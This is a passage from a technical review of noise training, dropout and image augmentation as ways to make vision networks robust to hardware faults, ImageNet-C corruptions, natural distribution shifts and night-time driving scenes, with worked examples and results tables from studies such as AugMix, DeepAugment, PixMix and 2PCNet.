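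Murray and Edwards tested their prediction on two small tasks. One network recognised the 26 letters from grids of 5 by 5 pixels, and the other decided whether a 16-by-16-pixel patch of a face showed an eye. At every training step, they changed each weight by a random proportion, up to 40% in either direction at the highest noise level, and they reduced the noise to 1% near the end of training. They trained 35 networks at each noise level, then removed up to 25% of the weights at random. Networks trained with more noise tolerated the removals better, even though removing a weight changes it by 100%, more than the training noise ever did. However, they tested the damaged networks only on the training images, so the results don't show how well damaged networks handle new images. Training with noise did help undamaged eye detectors on new faces, raising accuracy from 67.9% without noise to 75.4%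 at the highest noise level.

### Dropout and disturbances that act together

Dropout is a common training method that removes random units from the network at each step. Each unit's value survives with probability $p$ and otherwise becomes zero. To keep the average the same, the program divides the surviving values by $p$. In use, all the units are present. In the linear model, treating the inputs as the units, dropout multiplies each $x_i$ by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$, so the penalty is

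$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

This is the weight-noise penalty with $s^2 = (1-p)/p$. In the example with $p = 1/2$, weights (1, 1) give four equally likely outputs of 0, 2, 2 and 4, with an average squared error of 2. Weights (2, 0) give an output of either 0 or 4, with an average squared error of 4.

A unit that dropout removes behaves like a unit whose output is stuck at zero, so dropout is also a simple form of fault-aware training. Jim, Horne and Giles credit Sequin and Clay with showing in 1990 that disabling random hidden units during training makes a network more tolerant of failed units. This similarity applies only to faults that erase a value, whereas many hardware faults produce a very large one.

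In all these examples the disturbances are independent. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, give a formula that also covers disturbances that act together. They study networks in which training changes only the last layer. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of values that the fixed layers compute from an image and $\theta$ is the list of last-layer weights, then for alterations $g$ that preserve the label

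$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(\theta^\top \varphi(gx) - y)^2\big] = \big(\theta^\top \mu(x) - y\big)^2 + \theta^\top \Lambda(x)\, \theta$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\mu(x)$ is the average of $\varphi(gx)$ over the alterations, and the matrix $\Lambda(x)$ measures how much the entries of $\varphi(gx)$ vary and whether they vary together. The formula is exact for alterations of any size because the output is linear in the trained weights.

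Dimming changes inputs together, so unlike independent noise, it doesn't encourage a network to spread weight across them. If the same random brightness factor, with mean 1 and variance $v$, multiplies both inputs of the two-weight model, the penalty is $4v$ whether the weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1). A network can reduce the penalty only by relying on something that dimming doesn't change, such as the ratio of neighbouring brightnesses, which the extra layer of Lengyel and colleagues is designed to compute.

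### Averaging over transformations

For alterations that reflect a symmetry, such as mirroring, Chen and colleagues take another route. Let $f(x)$ be any quantity computed from an image, for instance the loss of a given network, and let $\bar f(x)$ be its average over all the transformed versions of that image. If transforming the images leaves their distribution unchanged, $f$ and $\bar f$ have the same mean, and

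$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX)\big]$$

The last term is the variation among versions of the same image. Averaging removes it.

Suppose a collection consists of two scenes and their mirror images, all four equally common. A network's loss is 0.2 on the first scene and 0.6 on its mirror image, and 0.8 on the second scene and 1.2 on its mirror image. The mean loss is 0.7 and the variance is 0.13. Averaging within each pair gives 0.4 and 1.0, so the mean is still 0.7 but the variance falls to 0.09. A training set is a random sample, so its average loss only estimates the loss on the whole collection. When that estimate varies less, the weights depend less on which images were sampled.

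In a simple statistical model with a flip symmetry, Chen and colleagues found that augmentation roughly halved the mean squared error, about as much as doubling the data would. They also trained ResNet-18 with random flips and crops on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Augmentation helped more when they used only half the training images, as expected of a method that reduces sampling error.

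The argument changes if mirror images do not occur in the collection, as with street scenes from a country that drives on the right. The true mean loss is then that of the two original scenes, 0.5, while the augmented loss still averages 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is a bias that more data will not remove. Chen and colleagues show that the bias is at most a distance between the distributions of $f$ on the original and the transformed images. Augmentation reduces the total error if the fall in variance outweighs the bias and can increase it otherwise.

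Bouyahia and colleagues tie this trade-off to the furthest that any alteration moves an image. If this distance is small, the augmented images are faithful to the originals, but the network still retains a lot of information about individual training examples. A larger distance reduces this memorisation but adds bias. They tested their theory with small rotations and shifts of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. However, Morisset and colleagues found in simulations that when the fixed layers do not match the true pattern in the data, augmentation can cut the variance substantially without bias rising steadily as the augmentation gets stronger.

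*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) also gives some direct evidence about the distance between real and augmented data. It trains classifiers with artificial images and compares their error rates on real and artificial ones. If a classifier errs on 10% of real images and 30% of artificial ones, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to some set of images must differ by at least 20 percentage points. On five of six datasets, generators with larger gaps in error rate tended to bring smaller gains. This is only a correlation, as a large gap doesn't by itself force the gain to be small.

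All these results measure bias relative to the distribution of the original training data. That distribution is the wrong reference for a network that will work at night, because engineers add darkened streets to the training data to cover scenes outside the daytime distribution. It is a better reference for hardware faults, because they are rare.

### Augmentation under distribution shift

A theory of augmentation for new conditions has to distinguish features that remain useful there from those that do not. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) do this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* for a linear model trained on data from several domains, such as wildlife cameras at different sites. The animal's appearance helps identify the species at any site, and so does the habitat, since a camera in a Guatemalan forest will not photograph African elephants. The exact arrangement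 of trees does not help at new sites, but with few training cameras it correlates with the habitat and the species, so the model learns it. More photographs from the same cameras do not remove this correlation. Gao and colleagues prove that the error on new cameras stays high when there are fewer training domains than domain-dependent features, and that randomising only the misleading features lowers it on average. Flipping the image leaves the trees correlated with the species, and randomising the whole background also removes useful information about the habitat.

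Pasting animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had also seen the same species raised the best score on new cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%. For tumours in tissue slides, the misleading feature is the colour of each hospital's stain, and randomising it raised the score on new hospitals from 75.3% to 90.5%. This gain may be larger because stain colour is easy to randomise without changing anything else.

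In the two-weight model, suppose the first input measures an object's shape and the second its brightness. Both equal 1 by day, but brightness falls to 0 at night. The weights (1, 1), which noise on both inputs favours, then give 1 instead of 2, while (2, 0) still gives 2. Noise on the brightness input alone has a penalty of $s^2 w_2^2$, which is zero for (2, 0) and $s^2$ for (1, 1), so it favours the weights that work at night. But (2, 0) gives 0 if the first weight fails, so protecting against darkness and protecting against faults can require different weights. A larger network can avoid this conflict by computing shape in several places, if it has spare units.

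Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, are more optimistic. They show that, for a given image, a small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights, and vice versa. In the two-weight model with weights (1, 1), adding 0.1 to either the first input or the first weight raises the output by 0.1. Training on many close variants of each image should therefore lead to a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss barely rises when the weights change. However, their theorem guarantees only that the least flat solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat one without it, and it assumes that the network fits all the augmented data perfectly.

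Yoo and Yoon also bound the error under any distribution shift. Their bound is the sum of three terms, which are the loss on the augmented data, a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers more of the space around each image, and half of a distance between the original training data and the new data. Augmentation does not reduce this distance. For day and night photographs the distance is close to its maximum, so the bound is as loose as Ben-David's. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) derives bounds for distribution shift when some of the labels are wrong. These bounds tighten as the number of training domains grows, but the risks that augmentation brings without a shift are still present with one.

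### Large disturbances and capacity

The expansions of Bishop and of Murray and Edwards hold only for small disturbances that average to zero. Night changes most of an image by a large amount, nearly always in the same direction. A hardware fault can cause an even larger change, because flipping one of the bits that set a number's scale may multiply the number by an enormous factor. Slopes at the undisturbed point are a poor guide to the effects of such changes. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −1 outputs 0 and has a slope of 0, so the small-noise penalty is zero, but if a fault adds 1,000 to the input, the unit outputs 999.

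Training with noise can still help where the expansion fails. Murray and Edwards acknowledge that their expansion is not quantitatively valid at 40% noise, but that level gave their best result on new faces. At higher noise levels, performance improved further but training became chaotic.

Very large disturbances also require a network that can treat them differently from ordinary values. Bishop's proof assumes a network flexible enough to fit the average target at every input, and a linear model is not. Suppose each input of the two-weight model has a 1% chance of a fault that adds or subtracts 1,000 with equal probability. The variance $s^2$ is then 10,000, and the best weights, $2/(2 + s^2)$, are about 0.0002 each. Weights this small keep faults from causing large errors, but they also reduce the output without faults from 2 to almost 0.

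A network with ReLU units can do better by computing $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 2)$ for each input, which leaves values between 0 and 2 unchanged, raises negative values to 0 and lowers larger values to 2. A faulty input can then differ from its correct value of 1 by at most 1, the variance falls to 0.01, and the best weights give an output of 1.99. This takes two units per input, and a fault inside one of those units can still exceed the limit.

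## Which image augmentations help against unseen corruptions, and by how much?

The best image augmentations have removed between just under a third and nearly two thirds of a classifier's errors on the standard sets of corrupted photographs. The gains are smaller on corruptions that don't look like the augmentations used in training, and some methods increase errors on certain corruptions.

### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

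The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It starts from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. A program applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images, each at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions fall into four groups:

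- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of photons) and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Bit errors can cause impulse noise, so the test already includes one effect of faulty electronics, although the noise is in the input image rather than the network.

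Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the images at the five severities of fog, and another network misclassifies 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The sums are 400 and 300, so the second network's corruption error for fog is 300/400, or 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these errors over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

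An mCE is a percentage of AlexNet's errors, not an error rate. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has an mCE of 76.7, but its error rate is 24% on clean images and about 61% on ImageNet-C, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020). AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% to 79%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors in both conditions, but corruption raises its error rate by about as many points as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this increase with a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, and found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

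The test is meant to measure robustness to corruptions that were absent from a network's training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask researchers who do so to report it, but allow training on other distortions. The rule matters because a network can learn to handle one corruption without becoming more robust in general. In earlier work they cite, training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types.

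### Training with noise

Adding random noise to the training images is the simplest method, but early results were poor. Rusak and colleagues suspected that the noise level was to blame. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best. That is enough noise to cover the picture in speckles, and it is well outside the range of Bishop's small-noise penalty.

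Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. However, Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. When the three noise types are excluded, leaving blur, weather and digital corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a gain about half as large.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with learned noise. A small second network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise $\delta$. Its weights $\psi$ train to raise the classifier's loss, while the classifier's weights $w$ train to lower it:

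$$\min_w \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\psi}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The total size of the noise is fixed, because otherwise the generator could make it strong enough to hide the image. In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% receive noise from the current generator and 20% receive noise from earlier versions of it. This last group helps the classifier continue to handle older kinds of noise, and results were about two points worse without it.

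The learned noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.1%, or 47.7% when the noise corruptions are excluded. This is only slightly better than well-tuned Gaussian noise, and the procedure is much more complicated. A second version, in which neighbouring pixels could vary together, produced noise that resembles snow. It did better than the first version on the snow corruption, but not overall.

### AugMix

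Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combine many mild alterations instead of one strong one. Their method alters an image $x$ in three steps:

1. Draw three chains of operations at random. Each chain has one to three operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterising the image (reducing its number of colour levels).
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights $u_1, u_2, u_3$ that add up to 1.
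3. Blend this average with the original image, using a random proportion $m$ between 0 and 1.

The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1 - m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} u_i\, \text{chain}_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can degrade an image until its label no longer fits. Averaging the outputs of several chains with the original image adds variety but keeps the result closer to the original.

AugMix also changes the loss. In $L_{\text{aug}}$, the network has to predict the correct label for every altered image. AugMix applies the ordinary loss only to the original image and adds a term that penalises different predictions for the original and two altered copies:

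$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_0 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_2 \| M]\Big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0 + p_1 + p_2)$$

Here $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's label probabilities for the original and the two copies, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bracketed average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

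Suppose there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and the first copy but 0.3 for the second copy. The average probability is 0.7, and the three divergences from it are about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.34. The penalty is their mean, 0.19, before multiplication by $\lambda$. The penalty would be zero if all three predictions were identical, even if they were wrong.

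Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Scores there are ordinary error rates. A standard network misclassified 26.9% of the images. Training on single random chains lowered this to 17.0%, mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%, so most of the improvement came from the variety of the random chains.

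On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported a baseline mCE of 76.7, so scores from different papers are hard to compare directly. The gain is more consistent, as Rusak and colleagues also measured a drop of about 12 points, from 77 for a standard ResNet-50 to 65 with AugMix.

In their tests, AugMix scored 48.3% on all of ImageNet-C, slightly below Gaussian noise training. With the noise types excluded, it scored 50.4%, about three points above Gaussian noise training. Combining the learned noise with Stylized ImageNet, which redraws training photographs in the styles of paintings, gave 52.6% on all of ImageNet-C and 50.6% without the noise types. But accuracy on clean images with this combination was 74.1%, compared with 77.5% for AugMix.

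### DeepAugment and PixMix

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images with neural networks. One network compresses and reconstructs images, and another increases their resolution. DeepAugment randomly alters each network's weights and intermediate values as it processes an image, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The resulting image is distorted but recognisable. The classifier trains on the original images and a distorted copy from each network. These alterations resemble injected hardware faults, but they happen inside the helper networks, and the classifier's own calculations remain correct.

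Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured error rates on ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 58.1% of the images. AugMix lowered the error rate to 49.2%, DeepAugment to 46.6%, and the two together to 41.0%.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with pictures unrelated to the task. These are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are computer-made patterns that strongly activate particular units in a network. The method starts with the original training image or an altered copy. It then does up to four rounds of mixing, each time adding or multiplying in one of these pictures or another altered copy of the training image. The label stays the same, since a fractal belongs to none of the classes. The idea is that fractals have edges and repeated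 structures that random noise lacks, so the network has to recognise objects among organised distractions.

PixMix lowered the error rate from 26.4% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 50.0% to 30.5% on CIFAR-100-C, a harder version with 100 classes. AugMix had error rates of 12.4% and 35.4% in the same experiments, but without its consistency penalty, which needs at least three times the memory per batch. In the original AugMix experiments, the penalty lowered the error rate on CIFAR-100-C by 3.9 points, so including it might remove most of PixMix's 4.9-point lead there.

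### Why noise training can hurt in fog

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large losses on some of them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same network in several ways and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C. One method was AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that an automatic search chose for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because CIFAR-10-C includes those corruptions.

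| Test images | Standard training, accuracy (%) | Gaussian noise, accuracy (%) | AutoAugment, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by almost 6 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 on contrast changes. The improvement almost disappears when it is measured by mCE with the standard network, rather than AlexNet, as the reference. Noise training then scores 98, compared with 100 for the standard network. The standard network's error rate in fog is only 10%, so the rise to 28% nearly triples the corruption error and offsets much of the gain on noise.

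Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which splits an image into waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the picture, such as a pale sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail. For a corruption $C$, they measure the proportion of the change that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X) - X)\|^2}{\|C(X) - X\|^2}$$

$C(X) - X$ is the difference between the corrupted and the original image, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. Training with noise therefore favours networks that rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which are the patterns that fog and contrast changes alter.

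The researchers tested this explanation by adding waves of one frequency at a time to the test images. Noise training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. With noise of a fixed size confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. A network that filtered fine detail out of its input also did better on noise and blur but worse on fog and contrast.

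But frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, where images hold much of the information needed to recognise objects. Training on nearly all the other corruptions raised accuracy on pixelated images from 73% to 94%, but raised accuracy in fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

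The damage also depends on how the noise training is done. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost about 10 points in fog and 9 on contrast. Rusak and colleagues' network lost only 2 in fog and none on contrast, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary images before noise training, and half the images stayed clean during noise training. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its dataset and architecture.

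Night images are both noisy and low in contrast, so noise training might help with one effect of darkness and make the other worse.

### Similarity between training and test images

Mintun and colleagues suggest more broadly that augmentation helps mainly when some training images look like the corrupted test images. AugMix includes no blur, but it overlays shifted copies of an image, which produces something like motion blur. In a small experiment, networks trained on overlaid geometric alterations did much better on motion blur than a standard network, while networks trained on colour alterations did no better. Test corruptions can therefore resemble training images even when they are left out of training.

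They measured similarity with a standard trained network. For each alteration $t$, they computed $v(t)$, the average change that $t$ causes in the values of the last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation method $A$ and a corruption $C$ is then

$$d(A, C) = \min_{a \in A} \big\| v(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[v(c)] \big\|$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random alterations from the method and $c$ over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration and not the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

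Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. The distance predicted the error well on 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6, but poorly on brightness.

If the gains come from similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and ripples. They adjusted the severities so that a standard network performed about as well on the new set, called ImageNet-C̄, as on ImageNet-C.

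| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random squares) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix each gain about 9 points on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian gains 1 point and AugMix gains 5. DeepAugment and AugMix together gain 17 points on ImageNet-C and 9 on the new corruptions. Broad methods thus keep more than half their gain, probably because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. The gains still vary by corruption. The combined method lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only 2 on dark sparkles.

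The three rows for learned noise and DeepAugment come from published models with different training settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The drop from one column to the other is more reliable because both columns use the same networks.

### Do the gains carry over to natural images?

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ both contain simulated corruptions. Because the corrupted and clean images show the same objects, any rise in errors must come from the corruption. But simulated fog may not resemble real fog.

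Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested many ImageNet classifiers on images with natural shifts. They controlled for clean accuracy because a better classifier usually does better on new photographs without necessarily being more robust. Robustness to simulated corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Augmentation and similar methods often failed to help, and training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts.

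Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They pointed out that ImageNetV2, one of the natural test sets, was an attempt to collect new photographs in the same way as the originals. Accuracy is 11–14% lower on ImageNetV2, but a later analysis attributed most of this drop to statistical biases in how people had selected the images. There is little reason to expect augmentation to correct such biases.

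New test sets contain images that differ more clearly from the training photographs. One of them, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pre-trained on 10 times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
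| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by almost 11 points with no improvement on ordinary photographs, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the gain. Augmentation also helped on a set of 1,000 real blurry photographs. Both results are evidence that gains from simulated alterations can carry over to natural images.

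Results on another of their test sets support the sceptics. It contains images of shopfronts from Google StreetView and varies one condition at a time. Classifiers trained on North American shops had roughly double the error rate on French ones, and no augmentation helped much. French shops differ in architecture and design, which ordinary image operations do not imitate. Even without augmentation, changes of camera or year had much less effect.

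The two groups disagree less than their summaries suggest. Taori and colleagues found the methods "often (but not always)" ineffective, and Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped with every shift. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity between the augmentation and the shift may explain the conflict, although they did not test natural images. If so, existing augmentations would help with paintings and blur, because they change texture and local detail, but not with unfamiliar buildings.

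### Augmentation and large pre-trained models

Most of these results come from ResNet-50 or smaller networks and date from 2019 to 2021, but newer work still builds on augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant approach that "consistently improves robustness" and develops a way to refine the parts of a network that withstand corruption. "Consistently" is too strong for individual corruptions, because Yin and colleagues, whose paper it cites for the claim, found that training with noise reduced accuracy in fog.

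Pre-training on very large image collections is the main alternative to augmentation. Mintun and colleagues tested a large network pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images. Its error rate was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄, so unlike the augmented networks, it did almost as well on the unfamiliar corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix came close on ImageNet-C, at 41.0%, but not on ImageNet-C̄, at 48.3%. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report that DeepAugment, combined with other augmentations, outperformed a model pre-trained on 1,000 times more labelled data. Which approach does better therefore probably depends on the networks and test sets.

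A billion photographs from the internet must include many that are blurred, dark or foggy. For models pre-trained on them, ImageNet-C no longer tests only unseen corruptions, and part of the benefit of pre-training may come from training on conditions similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet-R, since Instagram contains paintings and toys that ImageNet leaves out.

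These comparisons set augmentation against pre-training and do not measure what augmentation adds to a pre-trained model. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues cite evidence that for the best models of 2021, augmentation could raise clean accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in model size would. That suggests large models can still benefit, but clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, as the results for AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed. A direct test would train the same pre-trained model with and without augmentation and compare the two on corruptions that are rare in the pre-training data.

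## How far can augmentation close the gap between day and night?

In the more successful experiments, artificial night images have closed between a third and nearly nine tenths of the gap between day-trained and night-trained detectors. The detectors were trained without labelled night photographs, but the image converter used to get the highest figure was trained with them. Some methods made detection at night worse. The methods range from simple changes in pixel values to generating whole night scenes. A closer imitation of night helps only if the objects stay in their labelled positions.

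### Changing pixel values

Take three grey pixels from a day scene, on a scale from 0 to 255:

| Alteration | Wall | Coat | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | 220 |
| Brightness multiplied by 0.3 | 24 | 36 | 66 |
| Gamma correction, $\gamma = 3$ | 8 | 27 | 164 |
| Contrast halved | 110 | 130 | 180 |
| Solarisation above 128 | 80 | 120 | 35 |

Gamma correction replaces each value $v$ with $255\,(v/255)^{\gamma}$, which darkens dark tones proportionally more than bright ones when $\gamma$ is above 1. Halving the contrast moves every value halfway towards the mean, which is 140 here. Solarisation inverts values above a threshold, so 220 becomes 255 − 220 = 35. Greyscaling would leave these three pixels unchanged because they have no colour, but it would turn a red tail light with RGB values of 200, 30 and 30 into a grey of 81, almost the same as the wall. Greyscaling therefore discourages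 a network from relying on colours that street lamps distort, but it doesn't make the scene darker.

Brightness, gamma and contrast changes preserve the brightness order of pixels. If the sky in a daytime image is brighter than a coat, and the coat is brighter than a wall, they stay in that order. At night, however, the sky may be black and the coat bright in the headlights. These changes also give pixels of the same grey the same new value, so they cannot light a switched-off lamp without equally brightening a wall of the same grey. Solarisation can make the sky darker than the wall because it inverts bright pixels, but it would also darken a white van.

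Darkening a clean picture also leaves out most of the noise. If a program divides the value of a pixel that collected 10,000 photons by 100, the random error stays at 1% of the value, whereas a camera that collected only 100 photons would have an error of about 10 photons, or 10%. To imitate that camera, the program has to add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 - 1^2}$, or about 9.9 photons. The right amount of noise differs between a lamp and a dark road, but ordinary Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere.

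Even a crude alteration of training images can help a little. In *Dark Side Augmentation*, Mohwald, Jenicek and Chum (2023) trained networks to find other photographs of the same place, a task called image retrieval. Inverting the brightness of some training images raised the average score from 70.0 to 71.2 across three test collections, one of which includes night photographs. A learned day-to-night converter raised it to 72.7.

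### NightAug and unlabelled night images

Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *2PCNet*, add more of the features of night. Their NightAug program can change a picture's brightness, contrast and gamma, blur it, add Gaussian noise and insert artificial glare. It goes through these alterations one at a time:

1. It skips the alteration with a probability of one half.
2. Otherwise it draws a random strength between 0.2 and 1 and alters the image.
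3. With a probability of 0.6, it picks a random rectangle and restores the pixels there to what they were before this alteration.
4. It may then restore a second rectangle with a probability of 0.5, a third with a probability of 0.4, and so on.

This restores about one rectangle per alteration on average. The resulting picture has uneven light, so one part of the street may be dark and another bright. But the rectangles and the glare are placed at random, so their positions do not match those of the lamps in the scene. Objects stay in place, which keeps their bounding boxes valid, although a strong combination of alterations could hide a small object completely.

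NightAug is only one part of 2PCNet, which also learns from unlabelled night photographs. The detector first trains for 50,000 steps on labelled day images, with and without NightAug. Kennerley and colleagues then copy the detector. The copy, called the teacher, predicts labels for the night images. The original, called the student, trains on these predictions and on the labelled day images, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

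In its basic form, this scheme works badly at night. The teacher makes confident mistakes in dark and glaring areas, the student learns them, and they pass back to the teacher when its weights are updated from the student's. 2PCNet therefore combines the teacher's confident boxes with the student's candidate boxes, and the teacher assigns label probabilities to all of them, including the doubtful ones. The student learns to match these probabilities, with more weight on the confident ones. Kennerley and colleagues also shrink the student's night images early in training, so that the student learns to detect small objects from shrunken large ones, which the teacher labels more reliably at full size.

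They tested the parts on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector:

| Training | Average precision at night |
|---|---|
| Labelled day images only | 41.1 |
| Labelled night images only | 46.2 |
| Basic teacher and student | 31.7 |
| With the combined list of boxes | 45.2 |
| With NightAug as well | 45.8 |
| With shrunken night images as well (2PCNet) | 46.4 |

2PCNet gains 5.3 points over the day-trained detector and slightly exceeds the night-trained one. NightAug accounts for 0.6 of those points. It raises the score for small objects from 8.2 to 8.6 but lowers the score for large ones from 42.9 to 42.2. Every row in the lower part of the table uses unlabelled night images, so the experiment does not show how much NightAug would help a detector trained only on day images.

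2PCNet's lead over the night-trained detector also depends on the scoring. In these figures, a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. On a stricter score that averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the day-trained detector has 22.1, 2PCNet 23.5 and the night-trained detector 23.9, so 2PCNet closes about three quarters of the gap.

Similar alterations made a much larger difference to *Cooperative Students* (Yuan, Le-Tuan and colleagues, 2024), another teacher–student method. It also uses noise, blur, brightness, contrast and gamma changes, but sets the darkening according to the average colours of real night images. It also darkens random strips inside the boxes around objects, because a lamp may light only one side of a car. The changes to the whole picture raised the score on BDD100K from 41.3 to 47.9, and adding the strips raised it to 48.4.

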